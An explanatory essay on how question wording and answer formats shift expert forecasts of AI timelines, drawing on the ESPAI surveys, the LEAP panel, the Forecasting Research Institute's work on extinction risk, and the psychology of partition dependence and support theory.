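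Some other evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks. IT professionals who had 20 hours thought they could complete about 20% of a project, while others who had 100 hours thought they could complete 50%. At those rates, the whole project would take 100 hours and 200 hours respectively. But someone who expects the easy parts to come first could consistently believe both answers. The web-system result doesn't have this problem, because both groups there were estimating the same total.

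A survey about AI can ask experts when machines will do all of a job, or how much of it they will do by 2030. Anyone who converts the second answer into a completion date has to assume how quickly machines will take over the rest of the job. If the last tenth is much harder to automate than the first, a straight-line extrapolation will give a date that is far too early, even if the expert's estimate for 2030 was right.

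### How many categories to offer

Many surveys divide the future into periods and ask for the probability of each, rather than asking an open question. This can introduce another bias, partition dependence, in which probabilities lean towards an equal share for each category. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) demonstrated it with two questions about the same weather event. People gave higher probabilities when asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week than when asked how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, so someone with no other information would start from 1/2. The second suggests seven, which lowers the starting point to 1/7.

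Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found the same lean when people assigned probabilities to ranges of a continuous quantity, which is what a survey about dates asks for. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but experts in decision analysis still showed it. In their explanation, people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little. A simple formula captures the idea:

p = λ(1/n) + (1 − λ)b

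Here b is the probability the person believes, n is the number of categories, λ is the weight they give to equal shares, and p is the answer they write down. Take an expert who believes there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, with λ = 0.4. A survey might offer three categories: by 2035, from 2036 to 2060, and later or never. Another might divide the years after 2035 more finely and offer six:

three categories: 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 19.3%

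six categories: 0.4 × 1/6 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 12.7%

The expert's belief is the same in both surveys, but the probability reported in the first is nearly double that belief. Dividing the early years has the opposite effect. If the designer of the three-category survey splits "by 2035" into two periods, each of the four categories starts from 25%, and the expert's total for arrival by 2035 rises to 26%.

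Researchers can estimate λ by randomly assigning experts to the three-category and six-category versions. The two groups should have similar beliefs on average, so the gap between their answers is λ × (1/3 − 1/6), or λ/6. A gap of 6.7 percentage points gives λ = 0.4, and solving the formula for b then gives 10%. The correction is only approximate, because λ varies between people and some experts may treat the choice of categories as a hint about when AGI is likely.

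Survey designers can also ask for quantiles, the dates that correspond to chosen probabilities, instead of probabilities for categories. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares the two approaches using simulations and five surveys of 1,147 people. In the simulations, it took fewer quantile questions than category questions to identify forecasters' skill. That efficiency is useful for measuring skill, but quantile questions may still shift the dates people give in ways that category questions don't.

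### A percentage, or one in X

The largest known effect of an answer format in this field comes from questions about human extinction. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated long-run risks. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, most of them from Britain and the United States. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100, compared with medians of 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts.

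In a follow-up survey, the Institute asked people from the same sample of graduates to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It also showed them ten example probabilities, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median probability of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

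The examples may have acted as anchors. The new median is just below the 1 in 10 million given for a future president, so many people may have found the rarest event on the list and chosen a slightly lower probability. But the follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The format alone could have had a large effect. People seldom write a percentage below 1, and someone who means "possible but extremely unlikely" may put 1% on one form and one in a million on the other.

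Readers of the results have proposed experiments to test whether the 1-in-X format or the rare examples caused the low estimates. One is to keep the format but use only fairly common examples, such as a die landing on five. If the estimates stayed low, the format would be the main cause. Another is to express the rare examples as percentages, so that the chance of dying from lightning becomes 0.0003%. Low estimates in that case would mean that the examples were the main cause.

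Neither median is a very reliable measure of what the graduates believed. An answer of 1 in 15 million implies that human extinction by 2100 is 50 times less likely than a particular person being killed by lightning, and many of the graduates might have rejected that comparison if they had seen it. We also don't know whether the tournament's participants would have reacted the same way. An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

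The answer format affects timeline estimates less when the probabilities are moderate, because 50% and 1 in 2 are easy to recognize as the same. It matters more for the small probabilities at short horizons, for instance when a government asks how likely a dangerous capability is within the next six months. An expert's choice between 1% and 1 in 10,000 could then depend on whether the question asks for a percentage or a "1 in X" figure.

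### The range of LEAP's scenarios

The same issues arose in a dispute over LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its first survey described three states of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panellists would, at that time, choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert expected 28% to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. (These are expected shares of a vote, and reading them as probabilities causes a separate problem.)

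Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that even the survey's slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. It can also make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can slowly load a dishwasher. The survey offered no scenario in which progress stalled. Bouchard suspected that this range anchored the panel, and would have included little or no progress as the lowest option.

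Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP report, replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond both ends of the scale, so a panellist who expected stagnation could choose the slow scenario. More scenarios would also make the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. Murphy said that other questions in LEAP cover a wider range of outcomes, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The Institute was testing for framing effects within the panel.

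Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, added that if panellists had thought the slow scenario was a high bar, it should have received far more than 28% of the expected vote. Bouchard answered that the results of a single version can't rule out an effect of that version, because they don't show what the same people would have said on another scale.

The formula for partition dependence illustrates why Bouchard is right about this. Suppose the panel leaned towards equal shares with λ = 0.4, and its members expected a split of 24%, 60% and 16%. They would have reported 28%, 49% and 23%, which are the published averages. A panel without this bias would have reported the same figures if it expected them.

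Adding a stagnation option wouldn't make the scale neutral either. With four options and the same λ, a panellist who expected 2% of the vote to go to stagnation would report 11%. The Institute could measure the effect by giving the fourth option to a random half of the panel. On the three-option scale, everyone who expects stagnation should already count it under slow, so the combined share for slow and stagnation in one half should equal the share for slow in the other. If the combined share were 34% instead of 28%, as the formula predicts, the scale would have caused the difference.

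The scale may also have helped the panel. Detailed scenarios give everyone the same idea of "slow", a word that could otherwise mean anything from a complete halt to steady yearly gains. Panellists also learn from the range what the designers consider plausible. Using that information may be sensible, as with a published forecast, but it makes their answers less independent.

AI has advanced well beyond some of the slow scenario's limits since the 2025 dispute, especially in software and original research. This weakens the complaint that the scenario assumed too much progress, although the robots remain a harder test. These advances don't settle the objection to the scale, because the panellists in 2025 needed a clear way to say they expected almost no progress.

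## Asking for a date or asking for a chance

Before choosing units or categories, a survey designer has to decide whether to ask for a date or a probability. In the fixed-years format, the question gives a year and the expert estimates the probability that the milestone arrives by then. In the fixed-probabilities format, the question gives a probability and the expert estimates the year. Both answers are points on the same curve, so a group of experts should give the same forecast in either format, but AI researchers put human-level AI about twice as far away in the fixed-years format.

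### One survey, two formats

Most of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 round they wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone they could contact who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and they had tested the questions on people who talked through their reasoning.

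The organisers randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two formats and kept them in it for the whole survey, to avoid confusion. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability:

- Fixed probabilities: how many years will it be until you would give the milestone a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having been reached?
- Fixed years: how likely is it that the milestone will have been reached within 10, 20 and 50 years? (For some milestones the last figure was 40.)

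The random split makes this part of the survey an experiment. With a response rate of 15%, the sample may not represent the field, but this can hardly explain a difference between the two halves, since most people decided whether to take part before they knew which format they would get. Skipped questions can't explain much either. One respondent in ten left the most-skipped ordinary question blank. Even if all of them would have named a later date than everyone who answered, the true median would be only at the 56th percentile of the recorded answers. The formats differ by more than that.

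### The answers from 2023

The milestone that gets the most attention is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to think about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to assume that no major disruption held back science. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the answers separately for each format:

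| Question about HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The two medians for 20 years can be compared without fitting a curve to anyone's answers. In the fixed-probabilities group the median 50% date was 20 years away, so at least half the group put the chance within 20 years at 50% or more. In the fixed-years group the median chance within 20 years was 30%, so fewer than half did. The median 10% and 50% dates are both twice as far away in the fixed-years format, at 10 years rather than 5 and 40 years rather than 20.

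Medians matter here because answers to the fixed-probabilities question have no upper limit. A few people gave enormous numbers, so the mean was 1,310 years until a 50% chance of HLMI and about 457,000 years until a 90% chance. Extreme answers affect the means much less when the question asks for a probability, which can't exceed 100%.

Grace and colleagues summarise each group by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves. This puts the 50% date for HLMI at 2040 (17 years away) for the fixed-probabilities group and 2057 (34 years away) for the fixed-years group. The headline figure of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

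The effect also appeared for a much narrower milestone than HLMI, machines that can do the whole job of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-years group, half of the respondents gave this at least a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% put their 50% date at 2043 or earlier. The difference was greater for later dates. The fixed-years group's median chance by 2073 was 90%, but well over 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put their 90% date before then.

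When analysts pool the two formats, the researchers look more divided than either group does on its own. But researchers given the same format also disagree. In the fixed-years group, the middle half of answers for retail sales by 2043 ran from 30% to 90%.

### The effect over time

The fixed-years format produced later forecasts in 2016, when 352 researchers took part, and again in 2022 and 2023. News about AI has moved the forecasts nearly as much as the format does. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the pooled 50% date for HLMI became 13 years earlier, moving from 2060 to 2047. The two formats differed by 17 years within the 2023 round. A reader who compared a fixed-years survey from 2022 with a fixed-probabilities survey from 2023 would therefore greatly overstate how far opinion had moved.

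ESPAI avoids this mistake by repeating the same split each time. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes nearly all the questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues also tested the change from 2022 to 2023 within the fixed-probabilities group alone and found it statistically significant (p = 0.0001). Although the format makes it hard to say when researchers expect HLMI, there is little doubt that they came to expect it sooner.

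The latest round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. If the dates have moved closer again, the gap between the formats may have shrunk in years while staying the same as a ratio. For a milestone that one group expects in five years, a factor of two is still plausible, but a gap of 17 years is not.

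### Why fixing the year gives later dates

The split shows that the format matters but not why, because the two questions differ in several ways at once. The possible causes would leave different patterns in the answers, however, and the 2023 results already count against some of them. It helps to put both groups on the same footing. Drawing straight lines between the fixed-probabilities medians gives a rough chance for each of the years that the other group considered:

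| Years ahead | Fixed years (median) | Fixed probabilities (converted) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 77% |

Anchoring on the years in the question could explain later forecasts of HLMI, but it doesn't fit the forecasts of a more distant milestone. A researcher who reads "10, 20 and 40 years" may take these as the plausible range, so someone who privately expects HLMI in five years would give a later date. The same effect should make forecasts of distant milestones earlier. ESPAI also asked about the full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation, which respondents put much further off. The fixed-probabilities group's median for a 50% chance was 70 years. The other group was offered 10, 20 and 50 years, all nearer than that, so anchoring should have raised its probabilities. Its median chance within 50 years was only 10%, whereas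 the fixed-probabilities group's answers convert to about 23%.

A year's position in the list might still affect the chance experts give it. Suppose one random group were asked about 5, 10 and 20 years and another about 20, 40 and 80. Both would give a chance for 20 years, which is the longest period on the first list and the shortest on the second. A higher answer from the first group would show that the neighbouring years matter.

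People also write "50%" when they have no idea. The fixed-years format allows this, but the other doesn't, because there the 50% is part of the question. Partition dependence, the lean towards equal shares discussed in the previous section, would have a similar effect, since the milestone either arrives in time or doesn't. Both would pull answers in the fixed-years format towards 50%. That could account for part of the gap at 40 years, where the fixed-years format gives 50% and the other gives 77%, but it would not explain the gap at 10 years. If some of the fixed-years group answered 50% out of ignorance, their true median for 10 years would be even lower than 10%, and further from the other group's 23%. Counting the answers of exactly 50% at each horizon would show how common the habit is, as would adding a "don't know" box for a random half of respondents.

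People may also respond too weakly to the length of the horizon. They would form an impression of how likely HLMI is in the foreseeable future and then adjust it too little between 10 years and 40. Their curve would be too flat, so it would start above the other group's and end below it. The fixed-years curve is flatter, rising by 40 percentage points between 10 and 40 years, compared with 53 for the other curve. But it lies below the other curve at all three horizons, so something else must be lowering it. A cleaner test would give each respondent only one horizon. If people who see only "40 years" give nearly the same chance as people who see only "10 years", they are largely ignoring the horizon.

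Adamczewski reports that many respondents wrote exactly 0% or 100%. Half of those asked about FAOL within 10 years gave 0% or a number so close to it that the median was zero, and at least 15% gave 0% even for 50 years. For the retail salesperson, more than a quarter gave 100% by 2073. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities format can't express such certainty, because they are only asked about probabilities between 10% and 90%. Zeros affect the fitted results because a curve that has to stay near zero for 20 years will reach 50% very late. They have less effect on the raw medians. If everyone who gave HLMI a 0% chance within 20 years had written 2% instead, the median would still be 30%. Rounding can therefore add to the gap, but it can't explain the difference between 30% and 50%.

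The fixed-probabilities format has its own distortion because it assumes that the milestone will arrive. A researcher who sees only a 30% chance that HLMI ever arrives can't truthfully give a date for the 50% mark. The huge means suggest that a few wrote something like a million years. Others may have named an ordinary date anyway, which would make the group look more confident than it was. In the fixed-years format, the same doubters can give low probabilities. This explanation fits the HLMI answers, where the fixed-years probabilities are lower at every horizon. It fits the retail salesperson answers less well, because the gap was still large even though few people doubted that the milestone would arrive. Adding a "never" option would test the explanation, and the effect should be greatest for the milestones that people doubt most.

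Finally, the fixed-probabilities question asks for a number of years. As the previous section described, people who count units of time from the present give lower estimates than people who name an end point. This explanation fits the pattern best because it predicts earlier dates at every probability, for both near and distant milestones. The support is indirect, though, because that research didn't involve probabilities or AI. A third random group could test the explanation by giving calendar years for the 10%, 50% and 90% chances. If their dates were close to those of the fixed-years group, most of the effect would come from counting years rather than fixing the probability.

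### Producing a range and judging one

Psychologists have compared similar formats using questions with known answers. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people for two values that they were, for example, 80% sure would enclose a fact such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The intervals contained the right answer much less often than people expected, and some were only about 40% as wide as they should have been. People who chose between two given answers and stated their confidence were far less overconfident. The degree of overconfidence also depended heavily on how the interval was requested.

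Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson proposed an explanation in *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* (2007). In their model, a person recalls a few similar cases and treats them as representative. This does little harm when someone else supplies the range. If three of four recalled projects took less than 20 years, the person answers "75%", which may be wrong in that instance, but such answers are right on average. Relying on a few cases does more harm when the person has to produce the range, because so few cases seldom include the extremes.

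A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose someone recalls n cases at random and gives the range from the smallest to the largest. The recalled values divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, and a new case is equally likely to fall into any of them. Of these gaps, n − 1 lie inside the range, so the average share of new cases that the range will catch is:

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With four recalled cases, the range has a 3/5 chance of containing a new case. The person may feel almost certain that it will, because the range includes every case they can think of.

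For timeline estimates, the model of recalled cases predicts that people's 10% and 90% dates will be too close together, but not that they will be too early. In years, the fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI are indeed narrower. Their 10% and 50% dates are 5 and 20 years away, a gap of 15 years, while those in the other format are 10 and 40 years away, a gap of 30. As ratios they are equally wide, because the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date in both formats. Ratios are arguably the better measure for a delay, which can't be less than zero. On that measure, the lower half of the curve is earlier in the fixed-probabilities format but no narrower, and the model doesn't explain this shift.

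In the closest laboratory comparison, *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008), Ali Abbas and colleagues had people describe their uncertainty about a quantity either by giving values for fixed probabilities or by giving probabilities for fixed values. With fixed values, the answers were slightly but consistently more accurate and less often out of order, as when someone gives an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. This modestly favors the fixed-years format, but the study used ordinary quantities, so it is weak support for choosing 2057 over 2040 as the date for HLMI.

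### Which format is more accurate

AI Impacts hasn't chosen between the two formats. Grace and colleagues include both in all the results they display, and AI Impacts lists experts' inconsistency across question wordings as the first of the survey's serious limitations. Adamczewski notes that a purist might say the researchers have no stable opinion to report, but still favours pooling because people who use the survey need a single result. Pooling limits the error if one format is badly wrong. However, neither group of researchers gave the pooled date of 2047, and groups of unequal size would have produced a different year from the same beliefs.

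Outcomes could show which format is more accurate, and some are now known. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several sets of forecasts with what happened. In the December 2024 ESPAI round, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The comparison doesn't separate the two formats, but because the overall median was too late, the result is bound to favour fixed probabilities, the format that produces earlier dates.

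That advantage could be misleading. Once a milestone has arrived, whoever gave it the higher chance scores better, whether or not that chance was reasonable. A comparison limited to milestones that AI has reached would therefore favour the fixed-probabilities format even if its forecasts were far too early in general. A fair test needs a deadline and a list of milestones drawn up in advance, and must count the milestones that AI failed to reach by then. The ten-year forecasts from the 2016 survey are the natural place to start, because they came due in 2026. However, that survey had about an eighth as many respondents as the 2023 one, and so fewer answers per milestone in each format.

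Judges would also have to decide whether each milestone had been met. ESPAI counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. A task can meet that definition long before anyone carries it out, so the judges would sometimes have to estimate what a laboratory could have done, and they should do so without seeing the forecasts.

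The scoring itself is simple once both sets of answers are chances for the same year. Take the HLMI figures for 10 years, 23% and 10%, as if they were forecasts for a typical milestone on the list. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be:

| | Fixed probabilities (23%) | Fixed years (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives within 10 years | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Milestone does not arrive | 0.05 | 0.01 |

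The two formats would be equally accurate if one milestone in six arrived in time, halfway between the two forecasts. If more arrived, fixed probabilities would be more accurate. On a list of 40 milestones, that format predicts about nine arrivals and the other about four, a large enough difference to detect if the milestones are independent.

But AI milestones aren't independent, so the format with earlier dates would look more accurate across the whole list if AI progressed quickly over the decade, and less accurate if it progressed slowly. To find out whether a format produces better forecasts, and not just earlier ones, researchers would have to run the same random split on milestones in several unrelated fields, including fields like fusion power where progress has often disappointed.

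## Describing the same goal as tasks or as jobs

The wording of the goal can change forecasts even more than the choice between dates and probabilities. ESPAI has two descriptions of AI that outperforms people at everything: HLMI, which covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. The FAOL question came with the same instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. In both cases, the organisers also asked respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Grace and colleagues report these dates from three rounds:

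| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

(For the 50% chance of FAOL in 2016, the paper gives 2136 in one place and 2138 in another.)

The organisers put the two questions to different random groups, and in 2023 they received 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. No respondent answered both questions, so none can be shown to have contradicted themselves, but random groups should hold similar beliefs on average. The gap is also visible before any curve-fitting in the fixed-years answers, where the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

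Adamczewski found that individual forecasts of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 fell into two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average passes 50% in 2116 because the two clusters balance then, so that year doesn't represent a typical opinion. The average then rises so slowly that, in Adamczewski's version of the calculation, it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

### Why jobs shouldn't come later than tasks

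Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising, because HLMI seems to imply FAOL. The argument has two premises:

1. Every occupation is a task or is made up of tasks.
2. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

It follows that when HLMI arrives, machines can do every occupation, which is FAOL. So for any year t:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

FAOL can't come later than HLMI, though it could come earlier, since some tasks may not belong to any job. Yet in every round, the survey's answers put FAOL later than HLMI at both the 10% and the 50% dates.

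The first premise assumes that a job is no more than its tasks. This is true if a task is anything a worker has to do, which for a nurse includes deciding which patient to see first, noticing when a plan has stopped working and taking responsibility for mistakes. The survey's definition of FAOL even calls a whole occupation a task, requiring that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". Respondents may still have had something smaller in mind, because the same survey covers 39 short tasks, such as folding laundry and playing Atari games. It is easy to imagine a machine that could do everything on such a list but couldn't hold down a job for a year. Someone who read "task" this way could consistently give both dates, but their HLMI date would be for a lesser achievement than the one defined.

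The second premise is true by definition, but respondents may not have taken "every" literally. In the preprint of the study, Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, but of HLMI in only 24. HLMI includes that task, so it should come no earlier. Each task had only about 250 estimates, so the three-year difference could be due to chance. But respondents also expected HLMI before machines could do the whole job of an AI researcher. They seem to have treated HLMI as closer to "most tasks".

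The preprint suggests two other misreadings. Respondents may have counted physical work as part of occupations but not of tasks, in which case the gap would reflect the slow progress they expected in robotics. This is doubtful as the main cause, because when respondents named a job likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Some respondents may also have estimated when AI would be adopted across the economy, despite the instruction not to. This is plausible because "full automation of labor" sounds like something that happens in workplaces, and people could expect adoption to take decades longer than invention.

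The questions also differed in their assumptions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who fears a war or a ban on AI research could therefore consistently give FAOL a lower probability. To see how much this could explain, let q be the chance of no such disruption in the next 20 years, and treat the medians in the fixed-years format as one person's beliefs. If HLMI implies FAOL, then:

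P(FAOL within 20 years) ≥ q × P(HLMI within 20 years, given no disruption)

0.02 ≥ q × 0.30, so q ≤ 0.07

This person would have to believe that a major disruption is at least 93% likely. A more ordinary estimate, such as a 20% chance of disruption, would lower the 30% only to 24%.

### Naming the last job first

The FAOL group answered questions about individual occupations before forecasting when all occupations would be automated. They first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last, and estimated a date for that too. The HLMI group did not answer a similar series of questions first.

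Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers one account of how these earlier questions could change the answer. In this theory, people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself. If A and B are descriptions of the only two possible outcomes, and s is the strength of the evidence that each brings to mind, the judged probability of A is:

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

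People tend to judge an event more likely when its description is split into specific cases, because they think of cases they would otherwise have overlooked. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

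The theory's prediction is about descriptions joined by "or", whereas FAOL requires machines to master truck driving and surgery and every other job. Spelling out occupations therefore need not raise the judged probability of FAOL or make the dates earlier. The prediction applies instead to failure, since FAOL has not arrived by 2073 if surgery still needs people, or research does, or any other job does. Asking respondents to name a job that machines will be slow to master makes one of these possibilities specific, which increases the support for failure and makes the FAOL date later. The theory thus predicts the direction of the gap, provided that the earlier questions mainly brought obstacles to mind. Estimating a date for an easily automated job, such as retail sales, might have had the opposite effect.

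The size of the gap is harder to explain this way. In the fixed-years format, the median chance was 50% for HLMI within 40 years but 10% for FAOL within 50 years. A drop from 50% to 10% would require the support for failure to become nine times as large relative to the support for success. In the experiment on causes of death, splitting the category only about doubled the odds.

A simpler explanation is that respondents were being consistent with the answer they had just given. Someone who has dated the last job to 2100 can't sensibly date all jobs to 2060. The changes between rounds fit this. In the fixed-probabilities format, the average 50% date for the last occupation came about 32 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and the date for FAOL about 38 years closer. HLMI came about 12 years closer, and truck driving hardly moved. (These averages leave out extreme answers, and the first two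 are imprecise. The 95% interval for the last occupation runs from 5 to 59 years.)

An experiment could separate these effects from the effect of the word "occupation". The organisers could ask a random half of the FAOL group about all occupations first, and ask a random half of the HLMI group to name and date the last task before answering. If naming the last task moved the HLMI date decades later, much of the gap would come from thinking about the hardest case. If the FAOL date stayed late without the earlier questions, the wording or the missing assumption about science would be a more likely cause.

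### Extrapolating from progress so far

ESPAI also has an indirect route to a date, which doesn't ask respondents to forecast anything. They name the area of AI they have worked in longest, how many years they have worked in it, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. Grace and colleagues then assume that progress continues at the same rate:

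years from start to human level = years worked / fraction covered

If a researcher has seen a quarter of the distance covered in 5 years, the projected total is 20 years, of which 15 remain. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for FAOL. The paper's formula gives the total, so if the team didn't subtract the years already worked (median 5), the remaining time would be shorter than 19 years. Acceleration would also shorten it, and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, while 17% said the first half.

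This lends only limited support to the HLMI date. If the median area reaches human level in 19 years, half of the areas take longer, and HLMI requires machines to do every task. Grace and colleagues also point out that many areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), and machines might do all human work without every method reaching human level. They argue only that it would be surprising if most researchers' own areas reached human level much earlier or much later than AI in general.

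The economist Robin Hanson had used the same idea informally since 2012, and his estimates were much longer. He asked AI researchers he met how far their subfield had come in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, and hardly any had noticed progress accelerating. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Hanson's sample was small, perhaps 15 people, and not random, but the difference in experience between those people and the ESPAI respondents probably matters more. Hanson asked about two decades that ended around the time deep learning, the method behind today's AI, began its rapid rise. The typical ESPAI respondent in 2023 was describing the previous five years. If an area covered 5% of the distance in 15 years and another 15% in the next 5, a researcher who averages over all 20 years would see one percentage point a year and project 80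 more years. A colleague who arrived for the last five would see three points a year and project 27, even though the two agree on every fact about the area's progress. Small fractions also make the method unstable. Nobody can measure the difference between 5% and 10% precisely, but it changes the estimate by two centuries in Hanson's results.

### A different wording or a different goal

Two questions differ only in framing if exactly the same possible futures would satisfy both. By that test, some disagreements between surveys are not framing effects. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The survey also used the term high-level machine intelligence, but defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a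 50% chance by the 2040s. Machines could meet that definition while surgeons and judges were still better than any machine, so an expert could expect it in 2045 and FAOL in 2116 without contradiction.

The shared abbreviation HLMI causes mistakes. Sarma and colleagues report ESPAI's 69-year gap as a difference between FAOL and machines that do "most human professions", which would make the gap look like a reasonable response to two different goals. But ESPAI's HLMI covers every task, so by definition FAOL cannot come later, yet respondents predicted that it would. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of 296 researchers, adds to the confusion by using HLMI for both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence. Its human-level version requires machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks, which excludes the hardest ones.

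Respondents may not have understood the definitions as equivalent, even where they are. The organisers could check by asking each person how likely FAOL would be within a year of HLMI. People who answered 20% would be treating jobs as more than tasks, or adding the time needed for adoption. If most answered close to 100%, the gap would be a framing effect in the strict sense. It would then be worth showing them both of their dates and asking which they would change.

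The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues for discounting the later date, 2116, because researchers think more clearly about tasks. He considers that figure useful mainly for comparison with other answers to the same question. He may be right, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which date is wrong. A forecast about everything has to account for the hardest job. The FAOL group had at least considered that job, while the HLMI group apparently expected machines to do every task before they could do an AI researcher's job.

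### Which date gets reported

Most readers of the survey see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven gave at least one of the two dates: six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, but if the six had each picked a date at random, the chance of all six picking HLMI would have been 1 in 64.

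The preference may not be deliberate. HLMI comes first in the paper's summary and sounds more like the usual idea of AGI, and a writer may find 2116 hard to believe. VentureBeat put the 50% chance for "all tasks" in its headline and mentioned FAOL only in the body. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the median expert's answer as 2061, which is the HLMI date from the 2016 survey, and reports that "10% answered 2026", apparently a misreading of a 10% chance as a tenth of the experts.

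Adamczewski argues that publishing the two results separately makes it easier for readers to pick the one that fits their preconceptions, and therefore prefers to merge them into one curve. The merged curve reaches 50% in 2073, much later than the HLMI result alone would suggest.

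## Choosing past cases to compare with

The surveys described so far ask experts to judge a milestone from its description. A forecaster can also look at how long people took to reach other goals. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe both approaches in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A forecaster who takes the inside view thinks about the case at hand, including the plan and the remaining steps. The outside view instead bases the estimate on the record of a reference class, a set of similar past cases. They argue that the inside view "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios" and makes forecasts too optimistic.

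In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, each member wrote down how many more months the team would need to complete a draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from a comparable stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average, and had known all this when estimating 30 months or less. The team carried on as planned and finished about eight years later.

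Writing later in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman attributes the optimism to the number of things that can go wrong. Most are too unlikely to plan for, but at least one is likely to happen. If a project faces 20 independent risks with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

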